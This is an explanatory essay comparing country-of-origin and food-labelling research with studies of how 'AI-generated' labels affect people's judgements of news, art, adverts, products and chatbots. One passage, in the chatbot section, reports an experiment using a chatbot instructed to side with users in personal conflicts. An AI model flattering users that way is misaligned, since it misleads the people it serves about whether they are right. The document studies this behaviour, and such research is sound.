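Buyers' feelings about a country can outweigh the quality of its goods. *Unravelling Country-of-Origin* (Brijs, 2006) quotes a 2003 newspaper report about Umicore, a Belgian metals company that lost an American customer during the dispute over the Iraq war. Umicore asked whether the product or the price was at fault and, after much pressing, was told, "We're pissed off with Belgium". Researchers call such hostility animosity, and Leonidou and colleagues found that it goes with a worse image of both the country and its products.

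Consumer ethnocentrism is the belief that buying foreign goods is wrong because it leads to job losses at home. Verlegh reports that it is stronger in regions and industries where foreign competition threatens employment. He distinguishes it from national identification, the sense that one's country is part of who one is. Identification mainly makes people rate domestic products higher, while ethnocentrism also makes them rate foreign products lower.

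In practice, the sources of a country's reputation are hard to tell apart. Brijs recounts that American consumers reacted badly when Chrysler revealed that it was building its K-car in Mexico. They may have doubted Mexican workmanship or resented the loss of American jobs, and either could explain the reaction. *Toward a universal account of country induced predispositions* notes that researchers disagree about whether emotions belong in a country's image, and that most studies measure only beliefs about how products perform. The literature is therefore probably a better guide to beliefs about quality than to the other sources of reputation.

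Reactions to AI-made work divide in a similar way. One part is the believed quality gap, which is how much better or worse people think AI-made work is than human-made work. The other is process dislike, an objection to how something was made that would remain even if the quality were equal. If AI labels affect people as country names do, experience of good AI work should shrink the believed quality gap but may not change process dislike. Process dislike might be strongest among illustrators, translators and others whose jobs AI threatens, just as ethnocentrism is strongest among workers who face foreign competition. If people feel towards human makers as they do towards compatriots, they may rate human-made work higher without thinking any worse of AI-made work.

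### How much origin matters

Some people doubt that origin matters much to real buyers. The management writer Kenichi Ohmae claimed in 1989 that consumers don't care where a product comes from. *Research on country-of-origin perceptions*, a review of 417 articles published between 1962 and 2022, found contradictory results and continuing doubts about their practical use. Its researchers also surveyed American exporters and importers, whose average answers were only slightly above the middle of a seven-point scale.

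The pooled experiments do show an effect, but its size depends heavily on how researchers ran the study. Peterson and Jolibert (1995) combined 69 independent studies from 52 articles and papers, with 1,520 separate effect sizes. They measured the share of the variation in people's answers that the country of origin accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cheron and Propeck reproduce the averages:

| Type of study | Perceived quality | Intention to buy |
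|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Origin was the only information | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Origin was one piece of information among several | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| People read a description | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| People had the product in front of them | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The averages for all studies match those for studies that supplied only the origin, which suggests that most of the data came from those studies. The measure is a share of variation and has no plus or minus sign, so it can't show whether an origin helped or hurt.

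Converting these figures to standard deviations allows a comparison with the label gap. In a study that compares two equal groups, a share of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of nearly one standard deviation, and a share of 0.03 to about 0.35. The conversion is only approximate, because many of these studies compared several countries or had the same people rate them all. Even so, a gap of 0.35 would be well beyond the threshold of 0.1 that separates noise from a warning or an endorsement.

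*Assessing the Impact of Country of Origin on Product Evaluations* (Johansson, Douglas and Nonaka, 1985) compares origin with price to explain why origin would matter so much more on its own. People consistently take a high price as a sign of quality only when price is all they have to go on. In the study, 70 American and 82 Japanese students rated ten real car models on 13 attributes. Comparing the students' beliefs with published figures for some attributes, such as petrol consumption, made it possible to separate a prejudice about German cars from a correct belief about them.

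A smaller meta-analysis, Liefeld (1993), casts some doubt on how large the difference is. It pooled 24 studies of perceived quality and found an average effect of 0.22 when origin was the only information and 0.19 when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cheron and Propeck suggest that the sample was too small to detect one. People still judge identical products differently by origin when they have other information, according to Verlegh, who cites the 1999 meta-analysis.

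A product's country of origin can affect how people rate its quality more than whether they intend to buy it. Someone can think a Swiss watch is better than a Chinese one and still buy the Chinese one because it costs a twentieth as much. The gap was clearest among students, for whom origin accounted for 0.28 of the variation in quality ratings but only 0.05 of the variation in buying intentions. Among ordinary consumers, it accounted for 0.28 of the variation in buying intentions. Price may matter more to students.

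A more recent meta-analysis on brands, by Oduro, De Nisco and Petruzzellis (2023), combined 282 effect sizes from 166 articles published between 1984 and 2020, covering 499,563 observations. A better country image was moderately associated with better evaluations of the brand. The amount of other information people had was again one of the factors that helped explain why results differed between studies.

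These results suggest that experiments with AI labels may overstate the labels' effect. An experiment that shows people a picture and one line about who made it resembles the country-of-origin studies that found the largest effects. If the same people see both versions, they may also guess that the researcher expects a difference and rate the versions differently for that reason. How much an experiment overstates the effect should depend on what else people would normally know. A novel has a price, a publisher, reviews and perhaps a friend's recommendation, so a label would probably affect its sales much less than its ratings in a laboratory. An anonymous picture in a social media feed comes with almost no other information, so the laboratory figure may be about right.

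## When does a compulsory label stop being noticed?

Researchers running an experiment make sure that people see the label, but shoppers may never look at it. Two American food laws show how much this can matter, because economists had data from before and after each one. From 2009 until the end of 2015, grocers had to tell shoppers which country their beef and pork came from, and economists found no sign in sales records that people bought differently. In 2016 Vermont made food companies label genetically engineered food. The label had at most a brief effect on sales, and the best-known study of the law concluded that it had made people less opposed to the technology, although food companies had feared the opposite.

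### Country names on American meat

Congress ordered origin labels for meat in 2002, but a long fight over the details delayed them until March 2009. Shops then had to mark fresh beef, pork, chicken and some other foods with wording such as "Product of the U.S." or "Product of the U.S., Canada, Mexico". Restaurants, processed meat and turkey were exempt. Supporters of the law expected shoppers to pay more for meat they knew was American.

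Taylor and Tonsor (2013), in *Revealed Demand for Country-of-Origin Labeling of Meat in the United States*, tested this with the sales that grocery stores had scanned between February 2007 and March 2011. They used the Rotterdam model, a standard set of equations for how households divide their spending among competing goods. For each kind of meat it amounts to:

change in amount bought since last month = trend + change in total meat bought + changes in meat prices + season + effect of the label

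The last term applies only from March 2009. Turkey carried no label, so if the labels had made beef more or less attractive, people should have switched between beef and turkey in ways that prices did not explain. The estimated effects for beef, pork and chicken were all statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taylor and Tonsor still detected no effect when they allowed for people switching to other food altogether, looked at loin and mince separately, tested for an effect that lasted six months and one that built up gradually, and repeated the main analysis for eight regions.

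The test was less sensitive than that list suggests. Because the model explains month-to-month changes, a term that switches on in March 2009 and stays on measures whether demand began to grow faster or slower. By the paper's figures, the margin of error is about 2% a month either way for each meat. A single lasting jump of 3% in demand for beef would average little more than 0.1% a month over two years, which the model could not have detected. Earlier studies had estimated that demand would need to rise by 2% to 5% to cover the law's costs, so a jump of that size would have mattered. The data also combined American and foreign beef, so they would not show shoppers switching from one to the other.

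Surveys make a hidden effect less likely. Tonsor, Lusk and colleagues (2012), in *Mandatory Country of Origin Labeling*, reported that only 23% of people in an online survey knew the law existed, while 12% thought there was no such law and nearly two-thirds did not know. People can read a label without knowing a law requires it, but most shoppers the researchers questioned near the meat counter in Texas grocery stores said they never looked for the origin of fresh beef or pork.

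People regularly picked meat with an origin label over meat without one when the same researchers asked them to choose between products. Several earlier studies had also concluded that Americans would pay extra for American meat. But people in the online survey valued "Product of North America" about as much as "Product of United States", so their preference for American meat does not seem to have been very specific. Tonsor and colleagues suspect that asking people about origin makes them care about it while the interview lasts. The marketing experiments are consistent with this, since origin had a much larger effect when people knew nothing else about the product.

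The law cost money whether or not anyone read the labels. Taylor and Tonsor cite an estimate of $1.50 a head for cattle of purely American origin and $45.50 to $59 for cattle of mixed origin, which packers had to track separately. This gave packers a reason to avoid foreign animals. Taylor and Tonsor also cite an estimate that the law widened the price difference between Canadian and American cattle by about $6 per hundred pounds. Like the customs delays under Britain's 1887 Act, the rule could redirect trade even if consumers ignored the mark.

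Canada and Mexico challenged the US labelling law at the World Trade Organization and won. In December 2015 its arbitrators allowed Canada to retaliate by up to US$781 million and Mexico by up to US$228 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods* (2015). Congress dropped beef and pork from the law that same month. The US Department of Agriculture's *Removal of Mandatory Country of Origin Labeling Requirements* (2016), the rule carrying out the repeal, gave trade obligations as the reason and put the industry's saving at up to $1.8 billion. The department also noted that few firms had labelled origin voluntarily, and took this as evidence that shoppers would not pay enough to cover the cost.

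The beef label may come back. Just Food reported that in September 2026 President Trump gave the agriculture secretary 90 days to review the legal options. The Senate Agriculture Committee also included a compulsory label in its Farm Bill, which Congress has not passed. According to the Little Apple Post's *Senate Farm Bill advances mandatory country-of-origin labeling for beef* (2026), ranchers' groups support the label and the main meat-industry associations oppose it. Producers who expect to gain from a label can keep it on the political agenda even if shoppers ignore it.

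### Did Vermont's label calm people?

From 1 July 2016, Vermont required packaged food with genetically engineered ingredients to carry a plain statement such as "produced with genetic engineering". A federal law overrode this requirement four weeks later.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined 7,871 answers from surveys in Vermont and the rest of the country, three rounds before the label and two after. They used difference-in-differences, the method that Harvey had decided against for German trade, and subtracted the change in opinion elsewhere from the change in Vermont. These are the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most hostile or worried:

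| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

With the rounds pooled, Vermont's average fell by 0.24, from 3.85 to 3.62, while the average elsewhere rose by 0.04. The difference between the two changes is −0.28, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

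The study's headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a version of the model that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends. Opposition in Vermont was rising before the labels and rose again between the last two surveys, so this version attributes more of the drop in between to the label, 0.59 points instead of the simpler estimate of 0.28. The larger estimate is 19% of 3.08, the score the model predicts for Vermont after labelling, while the simpler one is about 7% of Vermont's earlier score. The 19% is not the fall in the number of Vermonters who opposed the technology, and percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1.

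The result also depends heavily on March 2016, when opposition in Vermont peaked. Comparing only the first and last surveys shows almost no change in either place. Publicity may have caused the peak. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that there was no campaign to sway opinion, because legislators passed the law without a ballot. But Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*, describe state-sponsored campaigns, public consultation and grassroots activity in Vermont while officials were writing the rules. If that publicity raised people's worries, they could have subsided once it ended, even without a label.

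The two surveys also asked different questions. Interviewers telephoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in the food supply. The national survey was online and asked how concerned people were that genetically modified food would pose a health hazard in what they ate over the next two weeks. Subtracting the change in one place from the change in the other removes a constant difference between the questions. It doesn't remove the effect of an event that changes the two answers differently, such as a food scare that raises concern about the next two weeks' meals but not opposition to the technology.

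The law's short life matters less because the labels outlasted it. General Mills, Kellogg's and other large companies had announced in March 2016 that they would label nationwide, and the big cereal brands kept the labels on until at least the end of 2017. But this meant the comparison states had labels too. If labels calm people, the study would understate the effect, though probably not by much, since Adalja and colleagues say very few people outside Vermont knew about the labels.

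So the evidence that the label reduced opposition is weak. The surveys are better evidence that it didn't cause lasting alarm, because after months of labelled food on the shelves Vermonters were no more hostile than in 2014.

### What people bought

Adalja and colleagues used sales records from about 10,000 grocery stores to study breakfast cereal, much of which contains genetically engineered maize or sugar. They found no detectable change in demand in Vermont when labels disclosing such ingredients became compulsory. Shoppers who wanted to avoid these ingredients could already look for a voluntary "Non-GMO Project Verified" mark. The compulsory label was also inconspicuous, and companies had not publicised it.

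The political argument over labelling did change sales. Adalja and colleagues used Google searches to measure local interest in GMOs, and found that this interest accounted for about a third of the uptake of new cereals with the non-GMO mark. In states debating a labelling law, new non-GMO products launched at the height of the debate would have had a 29% lower market share without the extra attention. The effect occurred whether the proposal passed or failed.

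In *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling*, Fan and colleagues (2022) found that sales of labelled soups fell by 5.9% compared with stores in other states in the month that Vermont's labelling law was in force, while sales of non-GMO products rose by 2.5% and organic products by 1.7%. All three movements reversed after the repeal, and sales of the soups then rose by 6%. They think attitudes had improved. But labels stayed on many packets for months after the repeal, so sales could also have rebounded because shoppers had stopped looking at them.

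Both results are far smaller than the experiments had suggested. Adalja and colleagues note that in hundreds of earlier studies, most of them surveys or laboratory tests, people would on average pay over 40% more for food without engineered ingredients. Poll answers were also a poor match for votes. In a 2016 poll, 88% of Americans favoured labelling, yet voters in Washington, Oregon and Colorado had rejected it in 2013 and 2014.

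### The federal "bioengineered" disclosure

The federal rule, compulsory since January 2022, uses a less familiar word, "bioengineered", and a higher cut-off of 5% engineered material, against 0.9% in Vermont. Companies may disclose through text, a symbol, a link to scan or a text-message service, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A 2017 study for USDA tested whether people could use the links. None of the 40 consumers interviewed in depth both recognised the link on the packet and connected it with information about the food.

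A plain symbol can alarm people who do see it. In May 2018, while the government was still drafting the rule, the International Food Information Council (2018) tested possible disclosures in an online survey. Food Safety Magazine reported that 31% of people had health concerns about a bottle of canola oil with no disclosure, compared with 50% when it carried a plant symbol with the letters "BE". The share was 51% with the word "bioengineered" added and 57% with "may be bioengineered". The difference between 51% and 57% could be due to chance, but vague wording may worry people more than a definite statement. Chinese platforms must use similarly vague wording when they tell users that content "might be" synthetic.

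Researchers since 2022 have mostly predicted that the federal GMO disclosure will have little effect. In the Chicago Booth Review's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* (2022), Adalja expected no impact in the short run, and his colleague Jūra Liaukonytė said the people who cared had "already made their choices". Both extrapolated from data that ended in 2017. In a university press release, *Mandatory labeling on genetically engineered foods may reduce customer purchases* (2022), Fan was less sure and called for studies of the federal rule itself and of long-term effects.

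### Why labels fade

A label can have little effect on the average person because few people notice it or because those who notice it don't care. In the simplest case:

average label gap = share of people who notice × label gap among those who notice

Suppose a label lowers ratings by 0.4 standard deviations among people who notice it. If everyone notices it, as in most experiments, the average rating falls by 0.4 standard deviations and the label is clearly a warning. If 20% notice it, the average falls by 0.08, which counts as noise.

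People have little reason to look for a label that makes no difference to them. Mince from Alberta tastes much like mince from Nebraska, and nobody can taste whether the maize in a cereal was genetically engineered. For people who do care, a compulsory label adds little if voluntary labels already identify the alternatives. A label also stops helping people choose if nearly everything on the shelf carries it. Taylor and Tonsor make this point about meat sold in the United States, most of which was domestic.

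Getting people to notice a label again may be easier than getting them to care about it again. The debates over GMO labels led people to search for information and changed what they bought, in some places without any new label. A label that most people have stopped noticing could become a warning again after a scandal, because the people who start looking may still dislike what it indicates.

A plain disclosure might calm people by giving them a sense of control, since people tend to judge a risk as smaller if they can choose whether to take it. Once labels are compulsory, someone who suspects that companies are hiding engineered ingredients can avoid them, and may worry less even if she never checks a packet. So a label that shoppers mostly ignore could still improve opinion. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest this and greater trust as possible reasons for their result, but they tested neither.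 The canola survey is consistent with this explanation, because people who suddenly see a symbol on one bottle have had no time to get used to it or to learn that they can choose another.

### Which of these conditions AI labels share

AI labels on entertainment seem likely to fade in the same way. A notice on every episode of an AI-made micro-drama doesn't help viewers judge whether the story is good, which they can do for themselves within minutes. As AI content spreads, more of what people see may carry the same notice, which would weaken it further. A label on a realistic news clip is different because viewers can use it to decide whether to believe the clip, while people buying mince have no similar use for an origin label.

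Hidden marks, like the scannable links on food, depend on people making an effort. California now relies on hidden data that people can check with a free tool. If shoppers did not connect a code on a packet with the food inside, few people are likely to run a picture through a checker. Platforms would remove that obstacle if they read the data and showed a notice.

A label can give people a sense of control only if they have an alternative, and with AI labels they often don't. A Vermont shopper who disliked the GMO label could pick up a verified non-GMO box from the same shelf. Someone who sees an "AI-generated" label in a social media feed has usually already seen the picture, and can only scroll past the next one unless the platform lets them filter out such content. Labels are therefore more likely to calm people who can use them to choose in advance, for example in a bookshop or a streaming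 catalogue.

Vermont's experience also suggests that the effect of the new AI laws may be hard to measure. The publicity around the GMO laws changed what people bought more than the compulsory label did, and the big brands put the label on packets in states that had not required it. If opinion of AI-made work shifts in Europe after August 2026, news coverage of the rules could be the cause, rather than the labels. And if global platforms show the European notices everywhere, there may be no country without labels left for comparison.

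## What does an "AI-generated" label do to people's judgement now?

In most of the fields researchers have tested, the label acts as a mild warning. People who see it rate an article as a little less accurate, or a picture as less likely to show a real event, by about 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations. The label has little effect on their opinions on policy, and on a chatbot it made no measurable difference. Results vary more when people are deciding whether to spend money. On Kickstarter, AI projects raised about 40% less once creators had to disclose AI use, while on a car-sales website an "AI-Generated" label led to more appointments but fewer purchases.

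### News

The best evidence on news text comes from a random sample of the British public, whereas most researchers recruit volunteers from paid online panels. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income on a page that resembled BBC News. Half saw a line at the end, "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence", beside a small icon. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, judging from the paper's margins of error.

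The label also made people slightly less interested in learning more about basic income, but had no detectable effect on their support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result. In that experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. Readers can weigh an argument for themselves but usually have to take a reported fact on trust, which may be why the label affects accuracy ratings more than opinions.

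Labels on pictures can mislead people about the text beside them. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the EU and the US whether the claims in social media posts were true. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. When an AI image illustrated a false claim, people correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

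Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. People who saw labels scored 0.41 on a standard measure of this ability, where zero means guessing, while people who saw none scored 0.47. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it means that the labels' benefit on one kind of post didn't make up for their harm on the others.

A detailed notice may reduce trust more than a short one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read news articles in a laboratory. A one-line notice left trust and willingness to subscribe about the same as with no notice. A detailed notice, which listed the tasks AI had done and confirmed that a human editor had checked the result, lowered both. Yet about two-thirds said they preferred the detailed version. With so few people, the pattern could easily be due to chance,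 but a list of tasks could plausibly make AI's part in the article seem larger.

### Art, adverts and things for sale

People seem to think less of a painting if they believe AI made it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites an experiment in which 565 people rated the same paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when these were described as "AI-generated" rather than "human-created". This comparison probably overstates how much the "AI-generated" label lowers ratings, because the "human-created" label may have raised them.

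Two tests of AI labels on adverts gave different results. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a field test in which disclosing AI involvement cut the click-through rate by about 31.5%. Without the label, AI-made adverts did well, especially when AI had also designed the packaging. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports a test of four ways of labelling a video advert, shown to 900 Americans, in which no label appeared to hurt performance. MediaScience ran that test with its own AI video business, so it has an interest in the result. If the five groups were of equal size, each had 180 people, too few to rule out a gap of −0.15.

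Le, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Saying "It's AI"*, ran four studies and found that people liked an advert more when they thought it explained AI's role clearly. The effect was stronger when the advert also signalled that the disclosure complied with regulations. The studies compared clearer disclosures with vaguer ones, so they don't show whether an advert does better with a disclosure than without one.

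The largest loss in a real market comes from Kickstarter, where people pledge money to projects that don't exist yet. Since August 2023 the site has required creators to explain how they use AI. Wang and Liang (2026) estimate in *How to Disclose?* that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. Together, these figures imply that the average pledge per backer also fell by about a fifth.

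That estimate comes from a difference-in-differences comparison with all other Kickstarter projects, so it includes anything else that turned backers against AI projects after August 2023. The researchers also identified AI projects by keyword search, and the rule may have changed which projects the search found, since creators who would once have kept quiet about AI now had to mention it. The true effect could be much smaller than 40%, though probably not zero. In four follow-up experiments, people were less willing to pledge when the disclosure described heavier use of AI or had a very upbeat tone, and more willing when it was specific and sounded sincere.

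The car-sales experiment was randomised, so its results are easier to interpret. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, worked with a large Asian website where the average car cost about $62,000. From November 2024 to August 2025 they showed 152,634 users different summaries of customer reviews. Some summaries listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, and others only its strengths. Each kind appeared with no source label, with "Human Editor-Generated" or with "AI-Generated". These are the totals for each group of roughly 22,000 users:

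| Summary | Outcome | No label | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | Dealer appointments | 1,752 | 1,709 | 2,164 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Purchases | 70 | 97 | 38 |
| Strengths only | Dealer appointments | 1,934 | 1,905 | 1,768 |
| Strengths only | Purchases | 85 | 110 | 87 |

On the balanced summaries, the AI label raised appointments by about a fifth and cut purchases by almost half. Choi and colleagues think that customers took the AI-labelled summary more seriously because they assumed AI had read a great many reviews, so the strengths persuaded them to visit a dealer and the weaknesses worried them when they had to pay. Their presentation also reports that the AI label "boosts purchase" when the summary lists only strengths, but 87 purchases against 85 is too small a difference to support that. The human label had the most purchases for both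 kinds of summary, though the numbers are small.

AI origin seems to help most where people think a machine has an advantage, such as reading thousands of reviews. Le and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people were more willing to recommend an advertiser that used AI to place its adverts than one that used AI to create them, provided they believed AI could handle complex tasks. Wang and Liang mention research in which disclosing AI in short videos made viewers more willing to engage, particularly if they thought the AI was capable. However, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label content, cites two 2026 studies that found lower engagement with labelled posts.

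### A person's own work

People who admit to using AI lose some of the trust of those judging them. Schilke and Reimann published 13 experiments on this in 2025, with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People lost trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but they lost more when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

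People who expect others to discover their AI use should therefore disclose it, but few have reason to expect that. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people unlabelled posts from before 2020, some original and some revised by an AI model. Participants found the revised posts as trustworthy as the originals and spotted the AI's work 49% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Ratings were highest for versions in which the researchers had asked the AI to add an idea that was not in the original. Labelling posts like these may reduce trust in them.

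### Chatbots

A plain notice that a chatbot is AI seems to have little effect on how people judge it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no measurable effect compared with no banner. The differences in how people saw the chatbot were all below 0.08 standard deviations, within the margin of error of about 0.11 for groups of about 650 people.

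A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. It reduced trust in the chatbot and the sense that it was objective by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but it did not change the influence of the chatbot's advice. People who read the warning were no less convinced that they were right and no more willing to apologise.

The participants probably knew they were talking to a machine, so they learned nothing new from the plain banner. Telephone calls are different because an AI caller can sound human. Wang and Liang cite a study of a logistics firm's voice chatbot, in which people were less likely to respond when it disclosed that it was AI, and another in which people kept trusting a cloned voice after learning it was artificial.

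### What happens to pictures without a label

Labelling some pictures as AI-generated may make unlabelled pictures seem more credible, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported a similar "implied truth effect", in which fact-checkers' warnings on some stories made people more likely to believe the stories without warnings.

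In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested how labels affected the judgement of 877 Instagram users in Germany. Everyone saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events had happened. One group saw no labels. In the other groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, which lowered the perceived authenticity of those images by about 0.27 standard deviations. The pictures without labels gained roughly 0.05.

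A gain of 0.05 in belief would count as noise for a single picture, but most pictures had no label. If all nine unlabelled posts gained equally, their combined gain was about 60% of what the three labelled ones lost. Six of the nine were real photographs, so people were right to believe them more. The other three were AI images that the researchers had left unlabelled, much as a platform might fail to label some.

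### Process labels and harm labels

One group in the German experiment saw the process label "AI-generated", and another saw a harm label, "Misleading", with a note that the post contained AI-made media and might mislead. Both labels reduced belief in the pictures. Since the process label had an effect similar to that of the harm label, participants probably took "AI-generated" to mean that the event shown hadn't happened. That was a sensible reading for these pictures, which mostly showed politicians, protests and wars.

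Treating the label as a reason for doubt is less sensible as a general rule. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, some of the AI images illustrated true claims, and people still doubted them because of the label. This happened even though people seem to understand the label's wording. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which "AI Generated" made people think of how content was made, while "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" made them think somebody wanted to mislead them.

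*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI in social media feeds, summarises work by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, who tested process labels and harm labels on misleading posts. Both reduced belief in the posts, but a label that mentioned only AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. A harm label, or one that combined both messages, discouraged sharing more. A process label is therefore less useful to a legislature that wants to stop forgeries spreading.

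### Suspicion without a label

People often suspect AI without any label to prompt them, and they are often wrong. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation, a news site on which academics write. The picture was either the original agency photograph or a close AI copy, with or without a line stating its source. The researchers offered the site's weekly newsletter and then asked whether the picture was AI-generated:

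| Picture | Thought it was AI | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photo, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photo, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI image nor the label significantly changed sign-ups. But people who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph.

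The label had little effect on sign-ups, even though suspicion went with a large difference in them, mostly because it changed few minds. It raised the share of people who thought the AI image was AI-made by about six percentage points. If that belief lowers a person's chance of signing up by ten percentage points, the label should have lowered sign-ups by about 0.6 points, and the study could detect only differences of more than about five. The same arithmetic applies to a food label that few shoppers notice.

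Suspicion may not have caused the 10-point gap. The researchers could randomly assign the pictures but not people's beliefs about them, and they asked about AI only after people had decided on the newsletter. Someone who disliked the article may have been more likely to call its picture fake. Adena and colleagues tried to address this by isolating the part of the belief that the AI label had caused. With this method, they found that suspicion lowered people's opinion of the news site, but their estimate was too imprecise to show whether it affected sign-ups.

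The paper also reports that AI images raise demand by about 10 points when people don't recognise them as AI-generated. This is misleading, because it compares people who took an AI image for real with people who took a real photograph for AI. When the researchers compared only people with the same belief about the picture they saw, whether it was actually AI-generated made no difference to demand.

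Dislike and suspicion of AI authorship go together elsewhere too. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that when pictures have no labels, people tend to credit the ones they like to human artists, whoever made them. The research could not establish whether liking a picture leads people to think a human made it or the reverse. Among book buyers, dislike probably comes first in many cases. Dibia analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found allegations of AI authorship in 4.4% of them. Complaints about shallow content were far more common in those reviews than in other critical reviews.

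Some of the reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or text that looked pasted from a chatbot. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening books came next at 5.7%, partly because reviewers spotted AI-made illustrations.

People's suspicion of AI work can also depend on whether they think it is mixed with human work. In a 2019 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all of which humans had written. Readers who thought AI had written all the profiles didn't trust the hosts less, but those who thought the set was mixed had less trust in hosts whose profiles they believed AI had written. This "Replicant Effect", as the researchers called it, suggests that people trust AI work less partly because they compare it with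 human work nearby.

A label can apparently affect how people look at a face as well as what they conclude about it. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in 30 people who saw real and AI-made faces with true labels, false labels or none. Brain responses were much the same for both kinds of face but differed with the label. People also took more looks at labelled faces, but shorter ones, although the signal associated with emotion didn't change. The researchers conclude that the label mattered more because the face gave viewers no reliable clue to whether it was real. This is surprising, since they had chosen AI faces that online raters agreed looked artificial.

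### Doubts about quality and dislike of the process

The label gap can come from the believed quality gap, for example if readers assume that an AI article contains mistakes they can't see, or from process dislike, the objection to AI's involvement itself. It can't come from a real difference in quality, because an article is equally good with and without a label.

When people don't know which work is AI-made, they often judge it as highly as human work, as with the LinkedIn posts and the newsletter sign-ups. Dibia cites research in which readers preferred AI poems to human ones for rhythm and beauty. He also cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues that matched 14,419 self-published novels and similar titles to Amazon sales records. Books that a detector flagged as substantially AI-written reached commercial scale and high sales ranks, and none disclosed AI use. So people who turn away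 from labelled work often do so without having noticed a fault. This doesn't mean that the average AI book is as good as the average human one, because detectors make mistakes and researchers tend to pick good examples of AI work for their experiments.

For factual text, much of the penalty looks like a belief about quality. Wang and colleagues gave half of their British sample a short, neutral explanation of generative AI before the article. Their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and about 0.08 among those who had. A few sentences might reduce a vague fear of something unfamiliar by two-thirds, but they would be unlikely to reduce a dislike of AI that much. However, a question about accuracy can't pick up much dislike of how an article was made, because someone who objects to AI replacing journalists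 can still think that the article is correct.

Readers may also overestimate how much of the work AI did. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who linked people's scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done everything. One participant in the newsletter study saw the label under the photograph and concluded that AI had written the whole article.

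Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that doubts about quality don't fully explain the loss of trust, which was smaller among people who thought AI was highly accurate but did not disappear. A follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examined why in an experiment with written scenarios. Disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed and less authentic, and so lowered trust. This is mainly a judgement of the person, but it may still involve quality, since people might expect a less committed colleague to do worse work.

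People's dislike of how something was made is clearest when the work is supposed to express feeling. Le and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Colleen Kirk and Julian Givi, in which companies that used AI to write emotional messages lost customer loyalty and recommendations because the messages seemed less authentic and caused what the researchers call moral disgust. The effect disappeared when the message was factual or when AI had only edited it, and it reversed when the AI-written message was compared with one copied from someone else. Customers apparently objected to companies presenting feelings as their own in messages the companies had not written.

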